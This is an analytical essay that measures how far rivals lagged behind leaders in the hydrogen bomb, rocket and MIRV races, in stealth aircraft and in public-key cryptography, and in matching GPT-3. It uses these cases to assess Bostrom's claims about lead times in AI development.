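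The fairest comparison is probably between Castle Bravo and RDS-37, which were both two-stage designs suitable for use as weapons. That gives a lag of 20 months. The 36-month figure compares a Soviet bomb dropped from an aircraft with an American device that no aircraft could lift. The 20-month lag falls in the gap between the short and long lags on Bostrom's list, so the sharp division between them is partly due to his choice of milestone.

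If a takeoff lasts one year, a rival nine months behind would start its own before the leader finished, but a rival 20 or 36 months behind would not. The hydrogen bomb race can therefore support opposite conclusions depending on how the lag is defined, just as the measured gap between two AI developers depends on the benchmark.

### Why the Soviet two-stage bomb took longer

A late start can't explain this lag, though it explained most of the Soviet lag in the atomic race. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Soviet Hydrogen Bomb Program* (2014), the Soviet government made the hydrogen bomb a high priority after its first atomic test in August 1949, some months before Truman's order. By then it also had reactors, uranium mines and experienced bomb designers.

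According to Sakharov's later account, the Soviet Union lacked the two-stage idea until the spring of 1954, when several Soviet physicists arrived at it at about the same time. RDS-37 followed roughly 20 months later. The Americans had taken almost exactly as long to get from Teller and Ulam's report to Mike. If Sakharov's date is right, nearly all of the 36-month lag arose because the Soviet Union discovered the idea later, and it was no slower than the United States at turning the idea into a bomb.

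Historians have proposed three routes by which the idea could have reached the Soviet team: spies, fallout from American tests, and its own research.

Physics Today's *Thermonuclear milestones* (1996) concludes that espionage helped early Soviet theoretical work on igniting fusion fuel, but that the Soviets developed many important ideas independently. Klaus Fuchs attended a secret conference on the Super at Los Alamos in April 1946 and left the laboratory that June, almost five years before Teller and Ulam's report. Bethe argued in 1952 that if the Russians had followed Fuchs's information, they would have wasted their effort on a design that failed. This is a little too dismissive, because in 1948 Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a scheme that he and the mathematician John von Neumann had worked out in 1946, in which radiation would compress a small amount of fusion fuel. However, Soviet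 physicists took another six years to see how to make a two-stage bomb from it.

There were also possible leaks after 1951. In January 1953, the physicist John Wheeler lost a top-secret document about the new bomb on a train, as the American Institute of Physics' *How the Nation's Hydrogen Bomb Secrets Disappeared* (2019) recounts. The FBI never found out what happened to it. Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman later claimed in a book that a spy at Los Alamos had given Moscow the secret. Historians considered their case sketchy but worth investigating, according to Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008). Neither the lost document nor the spy claim is good evidence that the two-stage design reached Soviet physicists.

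Hirsch and Mathews think the Americans may have given away the secret of the hydrogen bomb through the fallout from their Mike test. Strong compression packs neutrons so densely that heavy nuclei absorb many of them in an instant and turn into isotopes that don't occur in nature. Scientists discovered two new elements, einsteinium and fermium, in Mike's debris. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that a competent group could have inferred from such debris that the fuel had been extremely compressed, which he called the "key to the whole business". Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer had expected the Russians to learn from the test and had urged the Secretary of State to delay it.

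Bethe also thought three years was about the time the Soviet Union would need to analyse the debris and build a bomb. But the interval is weak evidence that Soviet scientists used the fallout, because it fits independent discovery equally well, and Hirsch and Mathews admit they don't know whether this happened. Sakharov recalled that he and a colleague collected fresh snow after the Mike test, hoping to find traces of the explosion. A chemist then poured the concentrated sample down the drain by mistake.

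The order of events favours the explanation that Soviet scientists found the better design through independent research. Soviet designers tested the layered bomb nine months after Mike and then tried to enlarge it, which would have been odd if they had already learned of something better from Mike's debris or Wheeler's lost document. Bethe objected mainly that the American discovery had depended on several accidents, so it would be "a most remarkable coincidence" if the Russians had taken a similar course. But Soviet scientists, unlike Teller and Ulam at the time of their discovery, knew that the Americans had achieved an explosion of about ten megatons. That was far beyond anything the layered design could do, so they had good reason to keep looking.

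That knowledge may have mattered more than any stolen document. Hirsch and Mathews cite the physicist Herbert York, who thought it very probable that the Soviet hydrogen bomb would have come much later without the American test. A leader that demonstrates a technology can shorten its own lead even if it keeps the design secret. Before the Mike test, Bush had hoped to avoid this by seeking an agreement to ban hydrogen bomb tests. He thought a ban would largely enforce itself because other countries would immediately detect a violation.

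### How China overtook France

Among the countries that followed the superpowers, a country's place in the atomic race did little to determine its place in the hydrogen race. The table uses each country's first two-stage explosion as the hydrogen bomb milestone.

| Country | First fission test | First two-stage test | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7.3 |
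| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6.2 |
| United Kingdom | October 1952 | May 1957 | 4.6 |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8.5 |
| China | October 1964 | December 1966 | 2.2 |

Britain was third both times, and its two-stage bomb is the best evidence that fallout can reveal a design. Bethe said British scientists told him in 1960 that they had got the idea from debris of the 1955 Soviet test, RDS-37, which the Americans had shared with them. He considered the British delay similar to the three years between Mike and RDS-37, but it was shorter. Britain tested a two-stage device 18 months after the Soviet test and exceeded a megaton after 24 months. If Soviet scientists had learned as much from Mike's debris, they could perhaps have tested a two-stage bomb in 1954.

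China tested its first fission bomb 56 months after France, but its first two-stage bomb 20 months before France. In May 1966, it tested a layered device with a yield of 220 kilotons to check its calculations. If that device counts as a hydrogen bomb, China had one 19 months after its first fission test. The two-stage test that December was at reduced yield. China exploded its first full-strength hydrogen bomb in June 1967, 14 months before the French test. Bostrom's table uses the 1967 date.

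France already had a working atomic weapons programme, but its designers did not find the two-stage idea until 1967, and they tested it the following year. Bethe suggested that France was slow partly because it collected fallout on the ground, where samples were poorer, and received no debris from the United States. China received no American debris either, and Bethe called its speed "a puzzle to which I have no solution".

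Every country that built an atomic bomb had to build enormous new factories for it, so a follower could not skip the years of construction. By the time these countries worked on a two-stage bomb, they already had many of the facilities they needed, and a good idea could save years. China could therefore test its first atomic bomb almost five years after France and its first two-stage bomb more than a year before France.

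## Satellites, human spaceflight and missiles: lags from one month to five years

The four rocket races in Bostrom's table include its shortest lag, one month for human spaceflight, and its longest, 60 months for the multiple-warhead missile. A general gap in rocketry between the two superpowers can't explain why these lags differed so much.

### Satellites

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1 on 4 October 1957, and the United States launched Explorer 1 on 31 January 1958, 119 days later. The US Army already had essentially the same rocket in 1956. The lag therefore reflects how long the American government took to change its plans after Sputnik more than how far behind its engineers were.

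Neither side's plans were secret. In October 1954, scientists from many countries, including the Soviet Union, met in Rome and recommended launching small satellites for the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme due to begin in 1957 (Eisenhower, 1957, *Statement by the President Summarizing Facts*). In January 1955, Radio Moscow announced that a satellite might be launched soon (NASA, *Seeking Government Support for a Satellite Program*). Around the same time, Wernher von Braun, who had led the German V-2 rocket team and now worked for the US Army, proposed a satellite called Project Orbiter.

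In mid-1955, the Eisenhower administration decided to separate the satellite from military missile research and put the Navy in charge. Time's *Why It Failed to Live Up to Its Name* describes how this ended Orbiter and created Project Vanguard, which had to develop a separate rocket. After Sputnik, the director of a Philadelphia planetarium called the decision an "astonishing piece of stupidity", because the Army's Jupiter missile was already well advanced in 1955.

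The administration had reasons, though. Deputy Secretary of Defense Donald Quarles gave them at a National Security Council meeting six days after Sputnik (1957). The satellite was not to interfere with the missile programmes, which had higher priority. Launching first had never been a major objective. The government also wanted to establish that outer space was international, so that satellites could pass freely over other countries.

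That last aim mattered because the Air Force was interested in spy satellites, and no country had a legal right to fly aircraft over another's territory. Invention & Technology's *How America Chose Not To Beat Sputnik Into Space* traces the idea to an early study by the analyst Kecskemeti. He suggested starting with a small "experimental" satellite that carried no camera and orbited above the equator, so that it would never cross the Soviet Union.

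Sputnik passed over practically every nation without drawing a protest, which settled whether satellites could fly over other countries. The United States therefore lost nothing on this issue by coming second. NASA's *Dwight D Eisenhower and a Nose Cone* reports that Quarles told Eisenhower on 8 October that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally", and that Eisenhower went on to ask about a reconnaissance satellite.

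Eisenhower told reporters the next day that the country could already have orbited a satellite, but only at the expense of other scientific goals and of missile development (The Harvard Crimson's *Satellite Maintains Steady Course* reported the remarks on 10 October). Later events support his claim that an earlier launch was possible, although he had a clear motive to make it after losing the race. Vanguard's crew was still struggling with a test vehicle when Sputnik flew, and its launch attempt on 6 December failed. The Army then brought out a satellite-ready rocket that it had kept in storage, as Popular Science's *The Interservice Rivalry that Delayed America's First Satellite Launch* recounts, and used it to launch Explorer eight weeks after Vanguard's failure.

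Bostrom labels this row "satellite launch capability". If that label is taken literally, the United States arguably had the capability in 1956, before the Soviet Union had flown the type of rocket that launched Sputnik. But Vanguard's failure is a reason to be careful about crediting a country with a capability it hasn't demonstrated. A milestone based on satellite weight would favour the Soviet Union, because Sputnik weighed 83 kilograms and the sphere planned for Vanguard weighed less than 10.

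### Human spaceflight

Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth on 12 April 1961, and Alan Shepard flew into space on 5 May, 23 days later. This gives the table's lag of one month. But Shepard's flight lasted only 15 minutes and did not reach orbit. John Glenn became the first American to orbit the Earth on 20 February 1962, ten months after Gagarin.

Glenn's spacecraft orbited at about 28,000 kilometres an hour, more than three times as fast as Shepard's capsule, and needed roughly ten times as much energy per kilogram. Shepard could use a Redstone, an Army missile derived from the V-2, but Glenn needed an Atlas, the first American intercontinental missile. Gagarin had flown on a version of the R-7, the Atlas's Soviet counterpart.

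Ten months is the better measure of the gap in what the two countries could do, because it compares equivalent flights. One month is defensible only if the goal was simply to get a person into space. Prestige was part of the contest. At the meeting after Sputnik, the official in charge of American information abroad urged the government to plan to win the next "great break-through", and gave a manned satellite and a trip to the Moon as examples. Eisenhower answered that the country couldn't try to outdo the Russians in everything.

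### Intercontinental missiles

The Soviet R-7 made its first full-range flight in August 1957, about 15 months before the American Atlas did in November 1958. Bostrom instead counts missiles in service, which puts the United States first, in 1959, and the Soviet Union four months behind, in 1960. As with the hydrogen bomb, the choice of milestone changes both the leader and the lag.

Both flight and deployment are reasonable milestones, but they measure different things. The R-7 could lift a heavy load, so it was an excellent launcher for satellites and later for Gagarin. It was an awkward weapon because its liquid fuel could not stay in the tanks, and crews had to fill them shortly before launch. Within days of Sputnik, Senator Stuart Symington, a former secretary of the Air Force, said that the Soviet Union had no operational intercontinental missile yet but would have one within two or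 three years, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Ike, Scientists Plan Discussions on Missiles* (1957).

When the R-7 entered service is also uncertain. A table of Soviet missiles in *The Origin of MIRV*, a case study of how the United States came to build multiple-warhead missiles, gives the date only as 1959 to 1961, so the lag in deployment could be anything from almost nothing to about two years.

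The same table lists only four deployed Soviet R-7s. In the early 1960s the United States had about ten times as many long-range bombers and missiles as the Soviet Union, although many Americans feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Soviet factories had concentrated on medium-range weapons that could reach American bases overseas, and their output of intercontinental missiles did not match the American rate of 1960 until about 1966. If the milestone is mass production, the United States led by about six years. So a country can lead in flight tests and still have far fewer usable weapons.

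### Missiles with several warheads

The earliest missiles with more than one warhead scattered them around a single target. In a MIRV system, a small manoeuvring stage called the bus carries the warheads after the main engines have burned out. The bus aims, adjusts its speed slightly and releases one warhead, then turns, adjusts again and releases the next. Each warhead falls freely after release, so small differences in speed and direction are enough to send them to targets tens or hundreds of kilometres apart.

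A missile that sends several warheads to separate targets needs warheads small enough to share it and a guidance system that can recalculate the flight path for each one. The United States had most of the pieces by 1962, according to a declassified government history that the National Security Archive's *Multiple Independently Targetable Reentry Vehicles (MIRVs)* summarises. Its weapons laboratories had designed small hydrogen warheads, and its space programme had upper stages that could put several satellites into different orbits. Those stages were the direct predecessors of the bus, the part of the missile that releases each warhead on its own path. Military planners also had a use for such a missile, since they had just found that they had more targets than missiles.

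The Pentagon decided to develop MIRVs in late 1964. It first tested them in 1968 and deployed them in 1970 on the Minuteman III, which carried up to three warheads (the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The End of MIRVs for U.S. ICBMs* gives the test and deployment dates). Alexey Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin write in the Stimson Center's *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs* that the Soviet government approved development in 1969 and began deployment in 1975, the year in Bostrom's table.

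Papers that a Soviet official left to an American archive suggest a slightly earlier date. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008) uses them to count ten Soviet missiles with MIRVs in 1974 and 86 in 1975. If ten missiles are enough, the lag falls from five years to about four, close to the lag for the atomic bomb.

Other milestones make it longer.

| Milestone | United States | Soviet Union | American lead |
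|---|---|---|---|
| Several warheads aimed at one target | 1964 (Polaris A-3) | 1971 (R-36) | 7 years |
| Separately aimed warheads on a land-based missile | 1970 (Minuteman III) | 1974 or 1975 (R-36M) | 4 to 5 years |
| Separately aimed warheads on a submarine's missile | 1971 (Poseidon) | 1977 or 1978 (R-29R) | 6 to 7 years |

The United States was at least four years ahead on multiple-warhead missiles, whichever milestone is used. These missiles are therefore much firmer evidence of a long lead than the hydrogen bomb, for which the lag can be as short as nine months, depending on the definition.

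Most of the lag came from a late start, as it did with the atomic bomb. The United States deployed a missile about six years after its 1964 decision, and the Soviet Union did so five or six years after its 1969 approval.

Soviet work on MIRV began late even though the idea was not secret. Time's *Busload of Megatons* described the "space bus" to its readers before the first American MIRV entered service. But to build one, Soviet engineers had to catch up in several fields at once, doing for themselves work the Americans had already done. RussianSpaceWeb's *R-36M missile* calls MIRV a "formidable engineering problem" that led them to propose guidance systems of unprecedented complexity. Arbatov and Dvorkin stress better gyroscopes, more powerful on-board computers and lighter warheads. *The Origin of MIRV* adds that the research behind accurate warheads included heat-resistant materials for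 their noses and satellites to map irregularities in the Earth's gravity.

The delay at sea supports this explanation. On land, Soviet designers could make up for heavy warheads by building bigger rockets, such as the R-36M, which weighed 211 tonnes at launch. Submarines have much less room for bigger missiles, and the Soviet lag there was about two years longer. Arbatov and Dvorkin blame the longer delay on the limited payload of Soviet submarine missiles and on slow progress in making warheads smaller and lighter.

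Missing technology was probably not the only cause of the five-year delay. In the early 1960s, Soviet probes to Venus had already released a second vehicle from a satellite in orbit, which needed at least a rudimentary version of the same skill. *The Origin of MIRV* notes that this did not lead to a Soviet MIRV, and argues from it that a weapon also needs someone who wants it. At the end of the decade, Soviet leaders were still arguing over what their missile force was for, so bitterly that participants called the dispute the "small civil war". According to Podvig, it ended with a decision to put multiple-warhead missiles in hardened silos. The available evidence doesn't show how much of the delay came from missing technology and how much from a lack of demand.

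American intelligence had expected a Soviet MIRV in 1971, three or four years too early. For the Soviet atomic bomb, the CIA's analysts had predicted a date four years too late.

The lead ended once the Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs in quantity. By 1978 or 1979 it had almost 500 missiles with more than 3,000 separately aimed warheads, while all American land-based missiles together carried about 2,200. The United States still had more long-range warheads in total and more accurate missiles. According to Podvig's archival figures, Soviet missiles were much less accurate than American intelligence believed, and in 1991 they were barely as capable of destroying American silos as American intelligence had thought they were ten years earlier.

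### Rockets in parallel

When Sputnik flew, American and Soviet engineers had been building large rockets for more than a decade. The V-2 had shown what was possible, and Drew Ex Machina's *America's First Satellite Almost* (2015) describes how both governments put most of their rocket work into weapons after the war. At the meeting after Sputnik, CIA director Allen Dulles said that the Soviet Union had concentrated on missiles more heavily than the United States had since 1945. Eisenhower agreed that the United States had made no all-out effort until a scientific committee under James Killian called for one. The United States still had several rockets close to completion by 1957.

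The lag between two such programmes is the difference between their finishing dates, so it can be very short even when each programme takes many years. Soviet engineers began designing the R-7 in 1949 or 1950 and first flew it in 1957. If the United States had started on large rockets only after Sputnik and worked at the same pace, it would have launched its first satellite around 1965. France launched its first satellite that year, eight years after the Soviet Union.

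The short lags are poor evidence that a rival could copy a rocket quickly, because in all three of those races the rival already had its own programme. Both countries also had little doubt that satellites and intercontinental missiles would work, so neither waited for the other to prove it. By contrast, Stalin ordered a crash atomic bomb programme only after Hiroshima, and the Soviet government approved MIRV development five years after the Americans did. When a rival started is more useful for predicting the lag than how difficult the technology is.

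### Races missing from the table

In all six of Bostrom's races, both superpowers tried hard and succeeded. If the follower abandons a race, it never reaches the goal, so there is no lag to measure. Leaving out such races makes the typical lag look shorter than it was.

The clearest omission from the table is the Moon landing. The United States landed two astronauts there in July 1969. The Soviet Union also had a lunar programme, but its N1 rocket failed in all four test flights, and no other country has landed anyone since. The landing was at least as important a symbol as Gagarin's flight, which the table includes. Bostrom mentions the Apollo programme in a note, as an example of what Cold War rivalry could mobilise, but doesn't count it as a race.

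Modern weapons may also be harder to copy than those of the 1950s. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue that weapons have become so much more complex that imitation no longer saves much time or money. Many other scholars of international relations assume that a rising power can catch up cheaply by borrowing the leader's research, and that globalisation makes this easier. Gilli and Gilli compare Germany's success in building battleships comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought* before the First World War with China's attempt to match American stealth fighters, which are shaped and coated so that radar has trouble detecting them.

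Andrea and Mauro Gilli explain in War on the Rocks that very small imperfections can cause a complex weapon to fail or expose an aircraft to enemy defences. Stolen blueprints don't give the thief the experience needed to find and remove these flaws, and Gady (2019) concludes in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* that espionage therefore helps much less than it once did. The Gillis also point to engines and software. They note in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that the engines of China's J-15 naval fighter were so weak that it could take off from a carrier only with half its fuel or half its missiles.

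The American F-117, the first stealth combat aircraft, became operational in 1983. China's J-20, the first from another country, entered service in 2017, 34 years later. A narrower comparison, with the F-22, an American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005, gives a lag of about 12 years. Both figures are far longer than any lag in Bostrom's table, and adding stealth as a seventh row would raise the median from 20 months to 36.

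This evidence counts against Bostrom's suggestion that globalisation and surveillance might shorten future lags. The Diplomat's *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US Through Intellectual Property* (2019) observes that, if the Gillis are right, the advantage of moving first in military technology may even be growing. But two cases a century apart can't establish a trend, and the stealth lag is ambiguous in the same way as the MIRV lag. China was a much poorer country in 1983 and was not in a stealth race with the United States, so some of the 34 years reflect a late start. *International Security* published responses to the Gillis' paper from the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh, with the Gillis' reply, in *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019).

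Owning stealth aircraft may not close the gap. Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026) reports a US Air Force analysis that found China attributes the success of stealth mainly to advanced technology, while the Air Force attributes it to using stealth as one part of a coordinated air campaign. The Air Force is not a neutral judge of its main rival, but a lag measured to the J-20's entry into service would miss this kind of difference.

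A lag can also overstate the leader's advantage, because a rival may counter a weapon without copying it. China has invested heavily in both stealth aircraft and air defences against them, and the Gillis acknowledge that better radar and signal processing have eroded some of the advantages of the early stealth designs. Being decades late in building a stealth aircraft matters much less to a country that can detect and shoot one down.

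## Public-key cryptography: discovered in secret, then again in public

Bostrom suggested a mathematical invention, public-key cryptography, as a closer match for AI than bombs and rockets. It lets people who have never met send each other secret messages. Mathematicians at a British intelligence agency discovered it in the early 1970s and kept it secret. American researchers independently discovered it a few years later and published it.

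### What public-key cryptography does

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, usually a long number, can read it. Until the 1970s, the sender and the recipient needed the same key, so one of them had to get it to the other without anyone else copying it. Banks sent dispatch riders across the country with keys in padlocked briefcases, as Singh recounts in *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*.

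The number of keys also grows quickly, because each pair of people needs its own. A network of n people needs n(n − 1)/2 keys. *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography* (Diffie, 1988) gives the totals as about 5,000 for 100 people and half a million for 1,000. The problem of sharing keys looked unavoidable, since two people with a safe way to share a key could use it to share the message instead.

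In public-key cryptography, the recipient makes two matching keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. Singh compares this to handing out open padlocks that anyone can snap shut but only the recipient can unlock. Someone can also encrypt a message with their private key. Anyone can then check it with the public key, so the encryption serves as a signature that nobody else can forge. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, secure websites, encrypted messaging apps and virtual private networks all use public-key cryptography.

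### The secret discovery

James Ellis worked at GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. In the 1960s, the armed forces were struggling to manage huge quantities of keys. Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, written in 1987, that everyone assumed a shared secret was necessary, so there was "no incentive to look for something so clearly impossible".

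He changed his mind after reading a wartime report from Bell Telephone about protecting speech on a phone line. In the scheme it described, the recipient adds noise to the line to hide the sender's voice, then subtracts it. An eavesdropper can't subtract the noise because only the recipient knows what it was. The sender and recipient need no shared secret because the recipient takes part in the encryption.

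One night in bed, Ellis wondered whether the same was possible for ordinary encrypted text, and he proved within minutes that it was. Ellis set out the proof in *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, a secret report of January 1970. It uses three enormous lookup tables, which an eavesdropper may also have:

1. The recipient picks a random number, looks it up in the first table and sends the result to the sender.
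2. The sender uses this result and the message to find an entry in the second table, and sends that back.
3. The recipient uses the original random number and the sender's reply to find the message in the third table.

If the entries are in random order, an eavesdropper has to search the tables one entry at a time. Tables with 2<sup>100</sup> entries would make the search hopeless, but nobody could build tables that large, so Ellis had shown only that some method might exist.

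Finding a practical method took almost four more years. Clifford Cocks (2008) recalled in *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography* that GCHQ's chief mathematician saw no objection in principle but couldn't think how to do it, and that several studies between 1970 and 1973 produced nothing useful. Cocks then solved the problem. According to Singh, it took him less than an hour after he heard about Ellis's idea.

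Cocks (1973) described the method in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, dated 20 November. It relies on multiplying two large prime numbers being easy, while recovering them from the product is very hard. Diffie gives a small example of the later American version. The recipient chooses the primes 17 and 31 and publishes their product, 527, together with the exponent 7. To send the number 2, the sender raises it to the 7th power, which gives 128. Anyone who knows the two primes can calculate that the exponent 343 reverses this step. The recipient raises 128 to the power of 343, divides by 527 and gets a remainder of 2, the original message. Factoring 527 is easy, so real keys use primes hundreds of digits long. Cocks used the product itself as the exponent, a difference that Ellis considered superficial.

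Two months later, Malcolm Williamson found another method, which needed three transmissions for each message. He described it in an internal paper, *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (1974). That autumn, he thought of a simpler scheme that lets two people create a shared secret key by exchanging messages in public. Suppose they openly agree on the numbers 3 and 17. One secretly picks 7, raises 3 to that power, divides by 17 and sends the remainder, 11. The other secretly picks 10, does the same and sends 8. The first then raises 8 to the 7th power, and the second raises 11 to the 10th. Each divides the result by 17 and gets the same remainder, 15, which is their key. With large enough numbers, an eavesdropper who sees both transmissions can't feasibly calculate the key.

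### The public discovery

Whitfield Diffie had the idea of paired keys in May 1975, while working with Martin Hellman at Stanford University. He had been thinking about digital signatures and soon saw that the same idea would solve the problem of sharing keys. The two men sent out a paper in December 1975, before they had a practical method.

One copy led Diffie and Hellman to Ralph Merkle, a Berkeley student who had already proposed a partial solution in a course in autumn 1974. In Merkle's scheme, one person sends a million small puzzles, each containing a key, and the other solves one at random. In Diffie's example, the legitimate users need a few minutes to agree on a key, while an eavesdropper with similar computers needs about a year to find it. Merkle rewrote the proposal, but his lecturer still couldn't understand it, and Merkle dropped the course.

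In May 1976, Hellman found a method of creating a shared key, the same one Williamson had thought of in 1974. *New Directions in Cryptography* (Diffie and Hellman, 1976) described the method but called the problem of a full public-key cipher "still largely open". The paper reached the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that autumn, and Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman began working on the cipher there. Their solution, now called RSA after their initials, appeared in a technical memo on 4 April 1977 and in a journal in February 1978.

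### Three lags

The table matches each British discovery with its American counterpart and measures the time between them.

| Discovery | GCHQ | Public researchers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption doesn't require a shared secret | January 1970 (Ellis) | May 1975 (Diffie) | 64 months |
| A practical cipher from two primes | November 1973 (Cocks) | April 1977 (Rivest, Shamir and Adleman) | 40 months |
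| A shared key from exchanged powers | Autumn 1974 (Williamson) | May 1976 (Hellman) | about 19 months |

As with the hydrogen bomb, the length of the lead depends on the milestone. If the milestone is a written description, the Americans came first, because a journal received Diffie and Hellman's manuscript two months before Williamson wrote up his second method on 10 August 1976. If any workable way for strangers to agree on a key counts, Merkle's puzzles came only about 11 months after Cocks's note.

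GCHQ was also behind on signatures. Its staff worried that a recipient couldn't be sure who had sent a message, and Cocks says Ellis learned the solution from Diffie and Hellman's first paper.

The 64-month lag is longer than any in Bostrom's table, and the 40-month lag is only nine months shorter than the atomic bomb's, even though public-key cryptography required no factories or uranium mining. The most likely explanation is that the public researchers didn't know anyone had succeeded. At first the problem seemed impossible to Diffie, as it had to Ellis. People who had heard it could be solved made much faster progress. Cocks needed less than an hour, and the MIT group needed several months after reading Diffie and Hellman's paper. After the American hydrogen bomb test of 1952, Soviet physicists at least knew that a ten-megaton explosion was possible. GCHQ's discovery produced no explosion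 or fallout for rivals to detect, so they had no similar reason to keep looking.

But academics may have lagged partly because they started later. The armed forces already had too many keys to manage in the 1960s. Diffie and Hellman were responding to the growth of computer networks and cheap digital hardware, which gave academics more reason to work on the problem in 1975 than in 1970.

Secrecy also seems to have slowed GCHQ. The agency took 46 months to go from Ellis's proof to Cocks's cipher, while the public researchers took 23 months to go from Diffie's idea to RSA. Ellis admitted that he was weak in number theory, the mathematics the solution needed, and only colleagues with access to secret work could help him. Diffie and Hellman could send their unfinished ideas to anyone, which gave them useful collaborators and competitors, and the gap narrowed with each discovery in the table.

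### What GCHQ did with its lead

GCHQ looked into building equipment, and its engineers preferred Williamson's method. According to Cocks, the technology of the 1970s wasn't good enough. Williamson (1976) estimated in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* that a minicomputer would take about five minutes to produce 1,600 bits of key. He thought special hardware could make it fast enough for telegraph messages, but he had begun to "doubt the whole theory" because he couldn't prove the method was secure.

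GCHQ may have underestimated its discovery, but slow computers were also an obstacle. Even after publication, commercial products didn't appear until about 1985, so GCHQ's lead ended years before the hardware was ready. According to The Irish Times' *Crypto Wars*, Ellis told Diffie when they met in 1982 that "you did more with it than we did".

### A lead that outsiders couldn't see

GCHQ and its American partner, the National Security Agency (NSA), could read their rivals' published work while keeping their own secret. This didn't guarantee good forecasts. According to Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article from the NSA's history centre, Ellis judged in July 1976 that Diffie and Hellman had little idea how to make their concept practical. They still lacked a full cipher, but Hellman had found the key exchange two months earlier. In October, an NSA official concluded in a memo that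 non-secret encryption was no longer a secret.

The public did not learn of the lead for another 21 years. GCHQ planned to reveal its work in 1987 but became more cautious after a retired intelligence officer published his memoirs, *Spycatcher*. It released Ellis's account in December 1997, a few weeks after his death. The cryptographer Matt Blaze (1997) shared it in *secret history of the development of PK crypto*, a post to a mailing list. He had occasionally heard intelligence people use the term "non-secret encryption", but no one could have measured the lead from that term alone.

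The evidence that GCHQ was first comes from GCHQ itself, so it calls for some caution. But the NSA's 1976 memo also mentions Williamson's 1974 paper, and Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention, as the Times Higher Education article *Going to War over Prime Numbers* reports. GCHQ later released more of the original documents, including two of Ellis's reports from 1970, which The Aperiodical covers in *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography*.

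The NSA may have discovered public-key methods before GCHQ. Bobby Inman, a director of the agency, claimed that it had, but offered no public evidence. Accounts differ on whether he meant the 1960s or the early 1970s. Interhack's *National Security Action Memorandum 160* presents a partly censored government memo about locks on nuclear weapons as evidence for the earlier date. But a need for secure locks doesn't show that the NSA had invented public-key cryptography, and the 1976 memo credits Williamson with the original description of a method that relies on the same hard problem as Diffie and Hellman's. Outsiders can't settle the question without more documents.

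Outsiders have the same difficulty judging the NSA's present abilities. Schneier guesses in *The NSA's Cryptographic Capabilities* that the agency probably has some mathematical breakthrough against public-key systems, but he can't say how far ahead it is. A list of past leads can include secret ones only if someone later revealed them.

### How well the analogy fits AI

Three people made the British discoveries with little more than pen and paper. Bostrom thought a small team or even a lone hacker might make the final breakthrough in AI, especially if researchers had already published most of the earlier steps. But it takes enormous computing power to train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at a given date. Someone who had the right idea would still need the money and chips to use it, so building a frontier model is more like building the atomic bomb than writing Cocks's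 short note.

The analogy works better for a single improvement in how developers train a model. Such an idea might fit on a few pages, and competitors might not know there was anything to find. But AI researchers usually need computers to test whether an idea works. Mathematics may also come to depend more on computing power, since AI models are making progress in pure mathematics and codebreaking.

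The length of a lead also depends on how many people are working on the problem. Bostrom notes that with very many projects, the first two would probably finish close together, but that there are rarely more than a handful of serious contenders. Merkle and Diffie, working independently, had their first ideas less than a year apart. GCHQ gained its longer lead when hardly anyone else was looking for a solution.

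GCHQ also had more reason for secrecy than AI companies usually do. Ellis wrote that cryptography is most valuable when adversaries know as little as possible about it. AI companies usually make money by selling access to their models, although they may keep stronger ones to themselves for a time. Once a model is on sale, outsiders can test it, record the date, and measure how long a rival takes to match it.

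## How long rivals took to match GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1

GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1 are language models from the American company OpenAI. Each was ahead of its competitors when it came out, so its release can serve as a milestone like the first atomic test or the launch of Sputnik.

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. A developer trains one by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model predicts a huge collection of text well. The main expense is the calculation this takes, usually called compute.

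In each episode, the time until the first rival matched OpenAI's model measures OpenAI's lead over everyone else. The time until the first Chinese match measures the United States' lead over China, and the time until the first open-weight match measures how long only a few companies controlled the technology. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, while a closed model is available only through its developer's service.

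### GPT-3

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, on 28 May 2020. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), Ben Cottier's study for the research group Rethink Priorities, traced how other developers caught up. Cottier did most of the research between April and August 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

Cottier calls a model "GPT-3-like" if it predicts text piece by piece, uses all its parameters for every prediction, and took at least 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations to train. GPT-3 took about three times that. Seven of the nine models he studied, including GPT-3, met the definition. He included the other two for other reasons, though they were clearly weaker.

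The first model better than GPT-3 was Gopher, from DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014. Cottier gives the lag as seven months, measured from the publication of GPT-3 to December 2020, when DeepMind had developed Gopher but not disclosed it. Outsiders learned that DeepMind had caught up only when it published its paper a year later, 18 months after GPT-3's. Cottier also estimates that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper about four months earlier than it did, so OpenAI probably had the model by January 2020. Measured from then to December 2020, DeepMind was at least 11 months behind.

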